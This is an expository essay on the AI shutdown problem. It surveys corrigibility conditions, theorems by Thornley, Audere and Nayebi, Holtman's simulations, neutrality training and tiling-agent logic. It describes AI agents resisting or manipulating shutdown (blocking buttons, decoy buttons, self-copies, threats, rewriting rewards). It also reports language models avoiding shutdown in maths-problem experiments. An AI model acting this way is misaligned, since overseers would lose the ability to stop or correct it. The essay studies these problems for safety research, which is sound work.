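The formal list covers much less than the informal one. Conditions 2 and 3 cover manipulation only where it affects the button, so an agent that lies about its progress to get more computing power may violate neither. The five conditions are about incentives, but Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that the informal ban on attempts to deceive is partly about the agent's intentions, so a direct formal version would probably need a formal definition of intent.

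Manipulating the button is difficult even to define. In the fixed-reward example, a manipulative action gives up some normal utility to change the probability of a press. But Soares and colleagues note that an innocent action can do the same. If an agent takes extra trouble to make a subagent obedient, its programmers may feel reassured and become less likely to press the button.

None of the five conditions mentions repairing the button. An indifferent agent has no motive to repair it, and Armstrong says it may even dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. It is debatable whether a repair condition belongs on the list. Arbital calls rebuilding a destroyed button a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves it out of the main specification, because we might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown to one that actively helps.

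*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) drops condition 3 for almost the opposite reason. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it might be good if the agent encouraged its makers to shut it down. This objection seems right for an agent that honestly reports a fault in itself. But condition 3 also covers agents that threaten people to get themselves shut down, so it would be better to narrow the condition than to remove it.

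The list also assumes the shutdown utility S is given, though Soares and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to write it. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) has a shorter list: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. This list has no separate condition on successors, and "competently" is less demanding than "maximizes N". An agent could therefore fall slightly short of maximizing N to keep its machines obedient and still count as useful.

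## What later shutdown theorems rule out and what each proposal gives up

Soares and colleagues proved their results only for utility functions of one form. Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents, including some whose preferences no utility function can represent. The theorems suggest that an agent with harmless-looking preferences will often try to control its shutdown button, even when it must sacrifice a lot to do so.

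### When an agent has a preference about the button

Suppose an agent has three options. It thinks its shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Its choice changes only these probabilities, not what would happen if the button were pressed or if it weren't.

A lottery is a set of possible futures with the probabilities that the agent assigns to them. Thornley's first theorem assumes six things about the agent:

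1. Option set independence: its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. Backward induction: it predicts what it would do next in each case, and judges its present options by those predictions.
3. Indifference to attempted manipulation: it doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button, though it may care whether the button ends up pressed.
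4. Indifference to harmless shifts: if it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
5. Transitivity: the relation "likes at least as much as" is transitive.
6. Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

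The proof first reduces the three options to a single comparison. By backward induction, each option is a mixture of a pressed lottery and an unpressed lottery. The pressed lotteries after "prevent" and "leave alone" differ only in what the agent has just tried to do, so the agent is indifferent between them by conditions 3 and 4. The same holds for the unpressed lotteries. Transitivity then lets us use one pressed lottery P and one unpressed lottery U for all three options.

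In the example, preventing a press gives a 90% chance of U, leaving the button alone gives 50%, and causing a press gives 10%. By condition 6, an agent that prefers U to P ranks preventing a press first. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another, so this agent tries to prevent a press. The same argument with U and P swapped shows that an agent that prefers P to U tries to cause one.

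The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between U and P. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. It again assumes option set independence and transitivity, and adds completeness, which requires that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. A person has a preferential gap between two careers if she prefers neither, and still prefers neither after the salary of one rises slightly.

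If an agent has no gaps in its preferences and is indifferent between X and Y, then anything it likes more than X it also likes more than Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y. Making either option even slightly better or worse therefore creates a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 36 pairs. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 pairs are ties and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

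The third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to change when it shuts down. It assumes option set independence, transitivity, completeness and what Thornley calls Pareto indifference, which means that the agent is indifferent between two futures if it achieves its goals equally well at every step and shuts down at the same time in both. It applies to any agent with some patience. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find nothing now and 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now and nothing at the next step, whatever happens later. Suppose also that it places no value on an extra step in which it finds nothing. By transitivity, it prefers finding nothing now, finding 101 facts at the next step and then shutting down to finding 50 facts now and shutting down immediately afterwards. It would therefore give up 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step, and a more patient agent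 would give up more.

One obvious response is to break condition 3 by training the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this could give much assurance. An agent can block the button, offer misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or create a copy of itself that ignores the real button. Training might make the agent averse only to the methods the trainers thought of, and even a general aversion to manipulation could be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Thornley also examines the other conditions and finds none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly keep it safe.

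### Indifference and sane bets

Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, found a conflict between just two conditions, assuming the agent's preferences aren't circular. Both concern an event the agent should be indifferent to, such as a button press, and a utility function it should otherwise pursue.

- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
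- Weak indifference: if one action has higher expected utility than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the probability of the event.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges extra to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also very good at persuading kings to surrender, so the country he visits will probably lose. The first letter of each action's name stands for the courier's destination, and the second for the country the agent bets on.

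| Action | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

NN and NS affect the war equally, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer NS to NN. SS is better than NS whichever country wins, so weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS. Sane betting then requires it to prefer SN to SS, and weak indifference requires it to prefer NN to SN, so its preferences form a cycle. A similar problem exists for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

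Audere treats weak indifference as one way to formalize conditions 2 and 3 of the 2015 list, and sane pure bets as one way to formalize condition 5. Utility indifference satisfies weak indifference but not sane pure bets. As the previous section showed, an indifferent agent values a first action only by the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button. It would therefore accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is almost certain.

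It isn't obvious that a corrigible agent should make sane pure bets. In the comments on *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, one reader imagines an AI that wants to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence and makes everyone love the AI. If people are equally unlikely to press the shutdown button in both cases, and the virus works sooner, the condition favours the virus.

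Another reader suggested that the agent should care only about what happens while its switch is on. This breaks the circle, but Audere replied that such an agent would risk a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that nobody will turn it off. The reader accepted this, and didn't want an AI planning to do well after its own shutdown anyway. Audere recommends looking for agents that violate one of the conditions in a limited way, so that their losses have a known bound. That seems right, since the danger from an agent that bets badly on its own shutdown is limited by the bets it can find.

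### An agent that can rewrite its reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a more sweeping result: no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions across a certain class of environments. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The environments contain three special elements:

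- an action that turns the agent off, after which its reward is 0 forever;
- an action that permanently replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that the reward function mistakenly scores above 0.

Nayebi's proof has three parts. First, the agent won't turn itself off if continuing is worth more than 0. Second, it will always rewrite its rewards if it can. For example, suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, the rewritten reward is a constant 3 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Rewriting is then worth 30, while earning ordinary rewards is worth at most 10. Third, Nayebi adds a state that gives half the constant reward and that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, so the agent has a reason to cause one.

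The result depends mainly on the agent rewriting its own rewards, and whether it would want to do so depends on how it judges its future. Nayebi's agent values rewritten rewards as much as the original ones. Holtman's agent judges every future by its current reward function. In Holtman's simulated car factory, such an agent can predict that a successor with a constant reward would have no reason to build cars, so it judges that rewrite to be a bad idea. When a petrol car earned 2 and an electric car earned 1, the agent was indifferent to raising the reward for electric cars to 1.5, because it would still build petrol cars. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more, because that could have changed what it built.

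The other two parts are weaker. The model contains no human who presses a button, so an agent that declines to turn itself off hasn't stopped anyone from turning it off. Condition 3 even forbids the agent to press its own button. The catastrophe argument is also hard to reconcile with the rewriting argument, because an agent that can get the full constant by rewriting has no reason to go through a catastrophe to get half of it.

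The proposition is therefore a reasonable warning about agents that care about the reward signal itself, but it doesn't show that the five conditions conflict for agents that judge the future by their current goals.

### Holtman's correction

Holtman's factory agent gets a one-off correction when somebody presses the button, calculated much as in utility indifference. Holtman's model differs mainly in treating the agent's reward function as part of the world, so other things can change it.

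Without the correction, the agent delayed the button press for the entire simulation once each lobbying action could postpone it by two steps. With the correction, it never lobbied at any of the five levels shown, from 0.2 to 5 steps of delay per action.

Holtman also adds a sixth condition to the 2015 list: the agent must maintain the equipment it needs to shut down properly. An agent with only the correction neglects this equipment. In one simulation, it did not give up a single petrol car to preserve its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the button was pressed. Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the expected value of a shutdown falls below a minimum.

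Holtman says that the resulting agent meets all six conditions, but the formal proofs cover only conditions 1 and 5. They show that the agent acts like a maximizer of the shutdown reward after a press, and like a maximizer of the normal reward, adjusted for the penalty, before one. They also rely on three boundary conditions:

- The agent always keeps its reward function intact.
- The reward functions give the same scores whichever of them the agent is using.
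- Nothing else in the world reacts to which reward function is in the agent's memory.

For conditions 2 and 3, Holtman relies on engineering. In the simulations, the agent left the button alone if tampering lowered a step's production by 1%, was indifferent if tampering didn't affect production, and pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised production by 1%. The designers therefore have to ensure that tampering lowers production. One suggestion is a remote centre that keeps sending signed messages permitting the agent to continue. People press the "button" by telling the centre to stop, and the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key to override this.

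The argument for condition 4 is partly a prediction. The penalty stops the agent from building a second petrol-car line that nobody can turn off. But it doesn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer sub-agents they can stop and redirect, since their own plans may change. This is plausible for many projects but much weaker than a proof.

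The boundary condition on keeping the reward function can also fail. Holtman imagines a magical cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,006, but a large enough offer would still work.

Like other indifferent agents, this one doesn't bet sensibly, and it ignores an upcoming button press when it invests. In one run, it spent the last step before the press upgrading its petrol-car line and never used the upgrade. Holtman adds that an agent can provably meet all six conditions and still lobby "for other reasons", so even a complete proof wouldn't rule out every kind of manipulation.

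### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi's own solution gives the agent five utilities and ranks them by weight. In the basic version, the agent sends a message and then makes one move. For that move, it can ask a human for approval and wait, act without approval, or turn itself off. The weights below are an illustration.

| Utility | Values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or turning itself off | 7 |
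| Access to the off switch | 0 if unchanged, down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 for no unwanted impact, down to −1 | 3 |
| The task | between −B and B | 1 |

Calling the weights a₁ to a₅, Nayebi requires each to be larger than the next, with three further gaps:

- a₁ > a₃ + a₄/2 + B·a₅
- a₃ > a₄/2 + B·a₅
- a₄ > (2B/|c_min|)·a₅

Here c_min is a negative value of the low-impact utility. If B = 1 and c_min = −1, the example meets all three requirements, since 7 > 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5, 4 > 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and 3 > 2.

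We can check that the task makes a difference only among options that satisfy all the higher utilities. Waiting gives a total of at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the agent lies, has a large impact and fails at its task. Not waiting gives at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the agent always waits. Waiting leaves the off switch usable, so the second utility is satisfied too. Among agents that wait, a truthful one gets at least 7 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 7 and one that lies gets at most 7 − 4 + 1 = 4. A truthful agent with no unwanted impact gets at least 7 + 4 − 1 = 10, and one with the full impact penalty gets at most 7 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 9.

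The last gap depends heavily on c_min, and the proof works only if c_min is the mildest penalty that can occur. If an action can have an impact of −0.1, its penalty under these weights is only 0.3, while the task utility can rise by up to 2. The low-impact weight would then have to be above 20.

In this construction, "otherwise pursue the normal goal" means "pursue it as far as the other conditions allow". In the basic version, the agent always waits, so its only remaining choice is what to say. It picks the truthful, low-impact message with the highest expected task utility, given how the human is likely to reply. If several messages are truthful and low-impact, it can still choose the truths that steer the human towards the reply that best serves its task. For condition 4, Nayebi stipulates that every new sub-agent inherits the same five utilities.

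Nayebi presents the five separate utilities as a way around the proposition about single reward functions, but the agent still maximizes their weighted sum. It would replace that sum with a large enough constant if it could, and if it valued the constant as Nayebi's proposition assumes. The basic version avoids this problem because the agent has no action that rewrites what it maximizes. A version published in 2026 penalizes changes to the agent's utilities or weights, but the penalty is bounded, so a large enough constant would still outweigh it.

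The guarantee is much harder to obtain when the agent acts repeatedly. Nayebi's theorem for this case requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible reward in one round. In the example, M is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ has to be below 1/41, and the agent would value a reward one step away at less than 2.5% of an immediate one. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because the margin for low impact is always less than a₄ and M is always more than 4a₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. Holtman's simulations use 0.9. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when the discount factor is high, but clipping the task reward alone can't raise the limit above 1/9, which doesn't depend on B.

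For a single move, the theorem allows for small errors in what the agent has learned. In the example, the probability of a safety failure is at most about 2.3 times a combined measure of the errors in the agent's utilities and planning, so a combined error of 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most about 2.3%.

An agent can meet these conditions without being beneficial. Nayebi gives the example of a fully obedient agent with a harmful task that its human always approves. If someone may have tampered with an agent, no program can always decide whether the agent will ever violate the conditions, since such a program would solve the halting problem. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

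### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent has preferences only between trajectories (complete histories) of the same length. It prefers finding 5 facts to finding 4 when both runs are short or both are long, but it has no preference between any short run and any long one. All 36 pairs in the earlier example become preferential gaps, so the second theorem no longer implies that the agent has a preference about the button.

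An agent that lacks a preference between two options could still pick either, so Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Dominance to make it leave the button alone. Roughly, the agent turns down an option that leaves it worse off at some run lengths and better off at none. Suppose preventing a press would use up resources and leave the agent with one fact fewer, however long it runs. The agent then leaves the button alone, even if preventing a press would make a long run much more likely. Timestep Dominance is similar to Audere's weak indifference condition, so the agent must also give up sane betting to avoid circular preferences.

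The training method uses a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Suppose an agent plays the same game four times and can earn 1 each time by collecting as many coins as possible for the length it chose, but each repetition of a length cuts the reward by 10%. Choosing the same length every time earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Choosing each length twice earns 3.8. If the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose each length with equal probability.

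Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, used this method to train agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Moving onto a button makes the game longer. They scored the agents on two measures, which Thorstad sets out:

- Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
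- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The maximum is 1.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. This is good evidence that the method can produce the intended behaviour in simple games, where the possible lengths are clear and a button is just another square. It is much weaker evidence about agents that could prolong their operation in ways their trainers hadn't considered.

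Thorstad objects that a neutral agent's losses grow without limit as the longer game becomes more valuable. Suppose a short game contains 1 coin and a long one contains 2. A neutral agent that chooses each length equally often and collects every coin available at that length has perfect usefulness, but it averages 1.5 coins, while an agent that always extends the game collects 2. If the long game contains 1,000 coins, the neutral agent averages 500.5 and forgoes 499.5. It still gets about half the coins in that case, but with ten lengths and all the valuable coins in the longest game, it would get only about a tenth.

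Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying taxes whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does its best at each length but ignores that it could choose a better length.

Cullen and colleagues recognize the problem and agree that expected coins are closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. The loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that would extend its run for 1,000 coins has a reason to resist shutdown when 1,000 coins are at stake. The loss matters less for jobs with a fixed duration, where the agent has no legitimate choice about how long it runs, but it could be severe for open-ended work.

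### Whether the theorems show that shutdown is hard

Thorstad also questions what Thornley's theorems imply about existential risk. The claim that matters for existential risk is that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe, but in the first theorem's setting nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

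A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. An urgent request then leads it to believe that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent prefers to shut down, and all six conditions can still hold.

A request can also change what the agent cares about in its own history. An agent that respects human preferences may be indifferent to manipulating a button in general but object once someone has asked it to stop, which violates condition 3. Thorstad concludes that the theorems support the claim of difficulty only if we also assume that agents will badly misjudge human preferences or care little about them. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what we want, but an agent can fall well short of that and still heed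 an emphatic warning.

This is a fair criticism of inferring catastrophe directly from the theorems, but it is less of an answer to the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues posed it. They wanted a safeguard for cases where the agent's goals are wrong, and an agent with the wrong goals may not count the catastrophe as a loss. Thornley's doubts about trained aversions also apply to an aversion to ignoring requests, which could be too narrow or too weak. Thorstad replies that trainers need this specific aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. Thornley and Thorstad therefore disagree mostly about what training will produce, which Thornley's theorems don't settle.

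Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to address that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that performs perfectly on the situations the agent has seen. In a new situation, we can take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the swapped function favours staying on. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to shut down. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

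The experiments Thorstad discusses had mixed results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to put shutdown above everything else cut its rate to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused much of it, though none of these models would have lost more than a few maths problems by obeying.

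## Conditions on an agent's trust in its own reasoning

An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone could still build a successor that doesn't. Any property we want to last therefore has to survive the agent's decisions about what to build next. An agent that can edit its own program makes such a decision with every edit, because each edit produces a new agent.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call them tiling agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Work on the problem asks for three things:

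1. The agent can approve a successor that reasons as it does.
2. It can do so without predicting each of the successor's actions.
3. Its trust doesn't weaken from one generation to the next.

MIRI calls the reason for condition 2 the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an AI general. Existing methods might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running an entire war would have to invent strategies that nobody can check in advance.

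Most of the early results concern agents that act only on formal proofs. MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to work like this, but considers proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares give the agent a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component can propose another action, along with a proof in some theory T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback otherwise.

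This agent never does worse than its fallback, as long as the theorems of T are true. Suppose it is considering a successor of the same design, with a fallback at least as good as its own. It could try to reuse our argument: the successor will take either its fallback or an action that T proves is no worse, so it will do no worse than its fallback. The last step requires the principle "if T proves F, then F" for every F of the form "this action is no worse than the fallback".

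Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this step. It states that T proves "if T proves F, then F" only if T already proves F. We can derive it from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves F, then F".
2. Add "not F" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove F.
3. T proves F exactly when adding "not F" leads to a contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
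4. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so "not F" contradicts T, which means that T proves F.

If T proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the fallback would then be the worst choice available. With a sensible theory, the agent can use the principle only for actions it can already prove acceptable one by one. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, defeats condition 2.

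The obstacle also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves when they can prove the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine can't prove that a new version using the same theory is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares found that it also has trouble proving that anything is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might happen to approve the best possible plan.

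Some self-modifications avoid this obstacle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs accept only modifications that come with proofs. Proving that a new sorting routine still sorts correctly doesn't require the theory to prove its own soundness. The obstacle returns when the new part is itself a reasoner, because the old part has to accept its future conclusions without seeing them.

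### Weaker theories and endless chains

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus every claim of the form "if T0 proves F, then F", let T2 add the same claims about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T0 and can't justify another rewrite in this way, so condition 3 fails. An agent that starts with T1000 reaches the same limit after 1,000 rewrites.

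Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an infinite chain of theories, each of which proves that all the theorems of the next one are true. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls this chain Marcello's waterfall. The theories are consistent, but they prove some false sentences, and an agent that relies on them can fail badly.

Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves everything as it was. The agent reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that waiting is fine. The agent repeats this argument every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

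The argument holds in the waterfall on every day, so each of its theories proves the false statement that some later agent will press the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that tomorrow's agent is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares therefore suggest viewing the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. This adds a fourth condition: an agent's trust in its successors must not let every generation leave the work to the next.

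Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, repairs the chain by having each theory prove less about the next. The theory Uₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". If ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic can prove the "if" part for any particular n by calculation, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

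The theories are also consistent if ZFC is. To see why, suppose ZFC were inconsistent and the number 1,000 encoded the first proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of U1000 would then be trivially true, so U1000 would be equivalent to Peano arithmetic. U999 would add only the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, U998 would add the consistency of U999, and so on down to U0. ZFC proves that every theory built this way is consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, U0 is consistent", which is equivalent to "if U0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

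If U0 were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it was, and would then prove its own consistency, which ZFC can do only if it is inconsistent. So U0 is consistent if ZFC is. The same holds for the later theories, because each theory proves that the next one is consistent. If the next one were inconsistent, the earlier theory would prove that too, and so would be inconsistent itself.

A successor's proofs of Π1 claims are trustworthy if its theory, Un+1, is consistent. If Un+1 proved a false claim "for every x, F(x)", it could also verify a counterexample by calculation and would contradict itself. An agent can therefore rely on its successor's proof that the world will never be destroyed, provided that a program can check this for any given moment. But "some agent will press the button" is a "there is" claim, and a consistent theory can prove false claims of that kind. The agent can't rely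 on its successor's proof that someone will press the button, so it has to press the button itself.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents with discounted rewards. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, the remaining rewards are together worth at most 1/1,024. The claim "this plan earns at least as much as the fallback" is then equivalent to a claim about every finite number of steps, which a program can check one case at a time.

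Each theory in the repaired chain is slightly weaker than the one before, because it can't prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so the loss of trust is much smaller than in the chain that ends at ZFC. A more awkward problem is that the agent can never approve an exact copy of itself, so it has to switch to a new theory at every step.

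### A trust parameter

Another workaround uses the same theory in every generation. *Vingean Reflection* calls it model polymorphism, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes it in detail. In a simple version, the theory contains a symbol k for an unspecified whole number. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that there will be no disaster in the next k steps. Under the theory's rule of trust, if k is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about k, the same claim holds for k − 1.

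Suppose tomorrow's agent uses this theory. It will act only after proving that no disaster will occur in the k steps starting tomorrow. From this, today's agent can conclude only that no disaster will occur in the first k − 1 of those steps. Today's step brings the total to k, so today's agent only needs to prove as well that today's action is safe. It can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same the next day.

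Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the claim the agent accepts is slightly weaker than the one its successor proved. The theory is also sound for every value of k, by induction. The rule requires nothing when k is 0, so all the theorems are true for 0. This makes the rule correct when k is 1, so all the theorems are true for 1, and so on. Since the safety claim holds for every k, no disaster ever happens.

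The parameter prevents procrastination too. To wait, the agent would have to prove that some agent will press the button within k days. Since k could be 0, the agent can prove this only by pressing the button today.

*Vingean Reflection* accepts that model polymorphism and the repaired chain both solve the two original problems, and proposes harder tests:

- In the imitation problem, an agent faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself settle the same decision. It should be able to save time by doing what the copy did. With a trust parameter, the copy's proof covers k steps, but the agent may rely on it for only k − 1, one too few for its own decision.
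- In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.
- In the AI suicide problem, an agent with a strict safety requirement can't prove that its future self will be safe, so it prefers to destroy itself. Model polymorphism passes this test because the agent can approve an exact copy. The chains of theories fail it, although their agents can avoid destruction by rewriting themselves at every step.

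The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent should act on "F is provable", "it is provable that F is provable" and so on exactly as it would act on F. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because an agent watching its copy can't tell how many layers of "it is provable that" the copy relied on.

One commenter argued that the imitation problem shouldn't have a general solution. If an agent trusts any action that it learns its copy will take, a reliable predictor could get the agent to take any action by telling it that it is about to do so. The agent would conclude that the action is safe and take it. The post now requires the copy to have made the decision without imitating anyone. This seems right, since the procrastination paradox also comes from a chain of agents in which each leaves the task to the next.

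### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Using probabilities is another way to avoid the obstacle, but an agent that reasons about its own probabilities faces a paradox. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below one half". If the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly, it cannot consistently assign any probability to G. If its probability for G is below one half, it is certain that G is true, so the probability should be 1. If its probability is one half or more, it is certain that G is false, so the probability should be 0.

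Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász weakened the requirement in 2013. Their reflection principle requires the agent to know its own probabilities only to within open intervals. If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the agent must be certain that it does.

G still cannot have a probability of 0.4, because the agent would then be certain that the probability lay between 0.3 and 0.5. A probability of 0.6 is impossible for a similar reason. But if the probability is exactly 0.5, the agent is certain that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, without ever being certain which side of 0.5 it is on. The agent can then give G a probability of 0.5 without contradiction.

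The principle also has to hold for all sentences at once. The proof that this is possible goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider all coherent assignments of probabilities to sentences, in a language with an extra symbol for "my probability". For each assignment A, call an assignment well informed about A if it is certain of every true statement that places one of A's probabilities strictly between two numbers.
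2. Every A has at least one assignment that is well informed about it, because all these statements are true together when the symbol stands for A. A mixture of two well-informed assignments is also well informed.
3. Take a series of assignments that converges to A, and for each of them an assignment that is well informed about it. If these well-informed assignments converge too, their limit is well informed about A.
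4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points, then guarantees that some assignment is well informed about itself.

Step 3 needs the open intervals. If A's probability for a sentence lies strictly between a and b, so does that of every assignment close enough to A. The step fails if self-knowledge must be exact. Suppose a sequence of assignments gives G probabilities that rise towards one half from below. Any assignment with exact knowledge of one of them is certain of G, so a limit of such knowing assignments is also certain of G. But an assignment with exact knowledge of the limiting value, one half, must be certain that G is false.

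MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, since the agent can talk about its own probabilities almost as if it could define truth. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to find them. No program can compute them to a known accuracy, because they are coherent with arithmetic, and such a program would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

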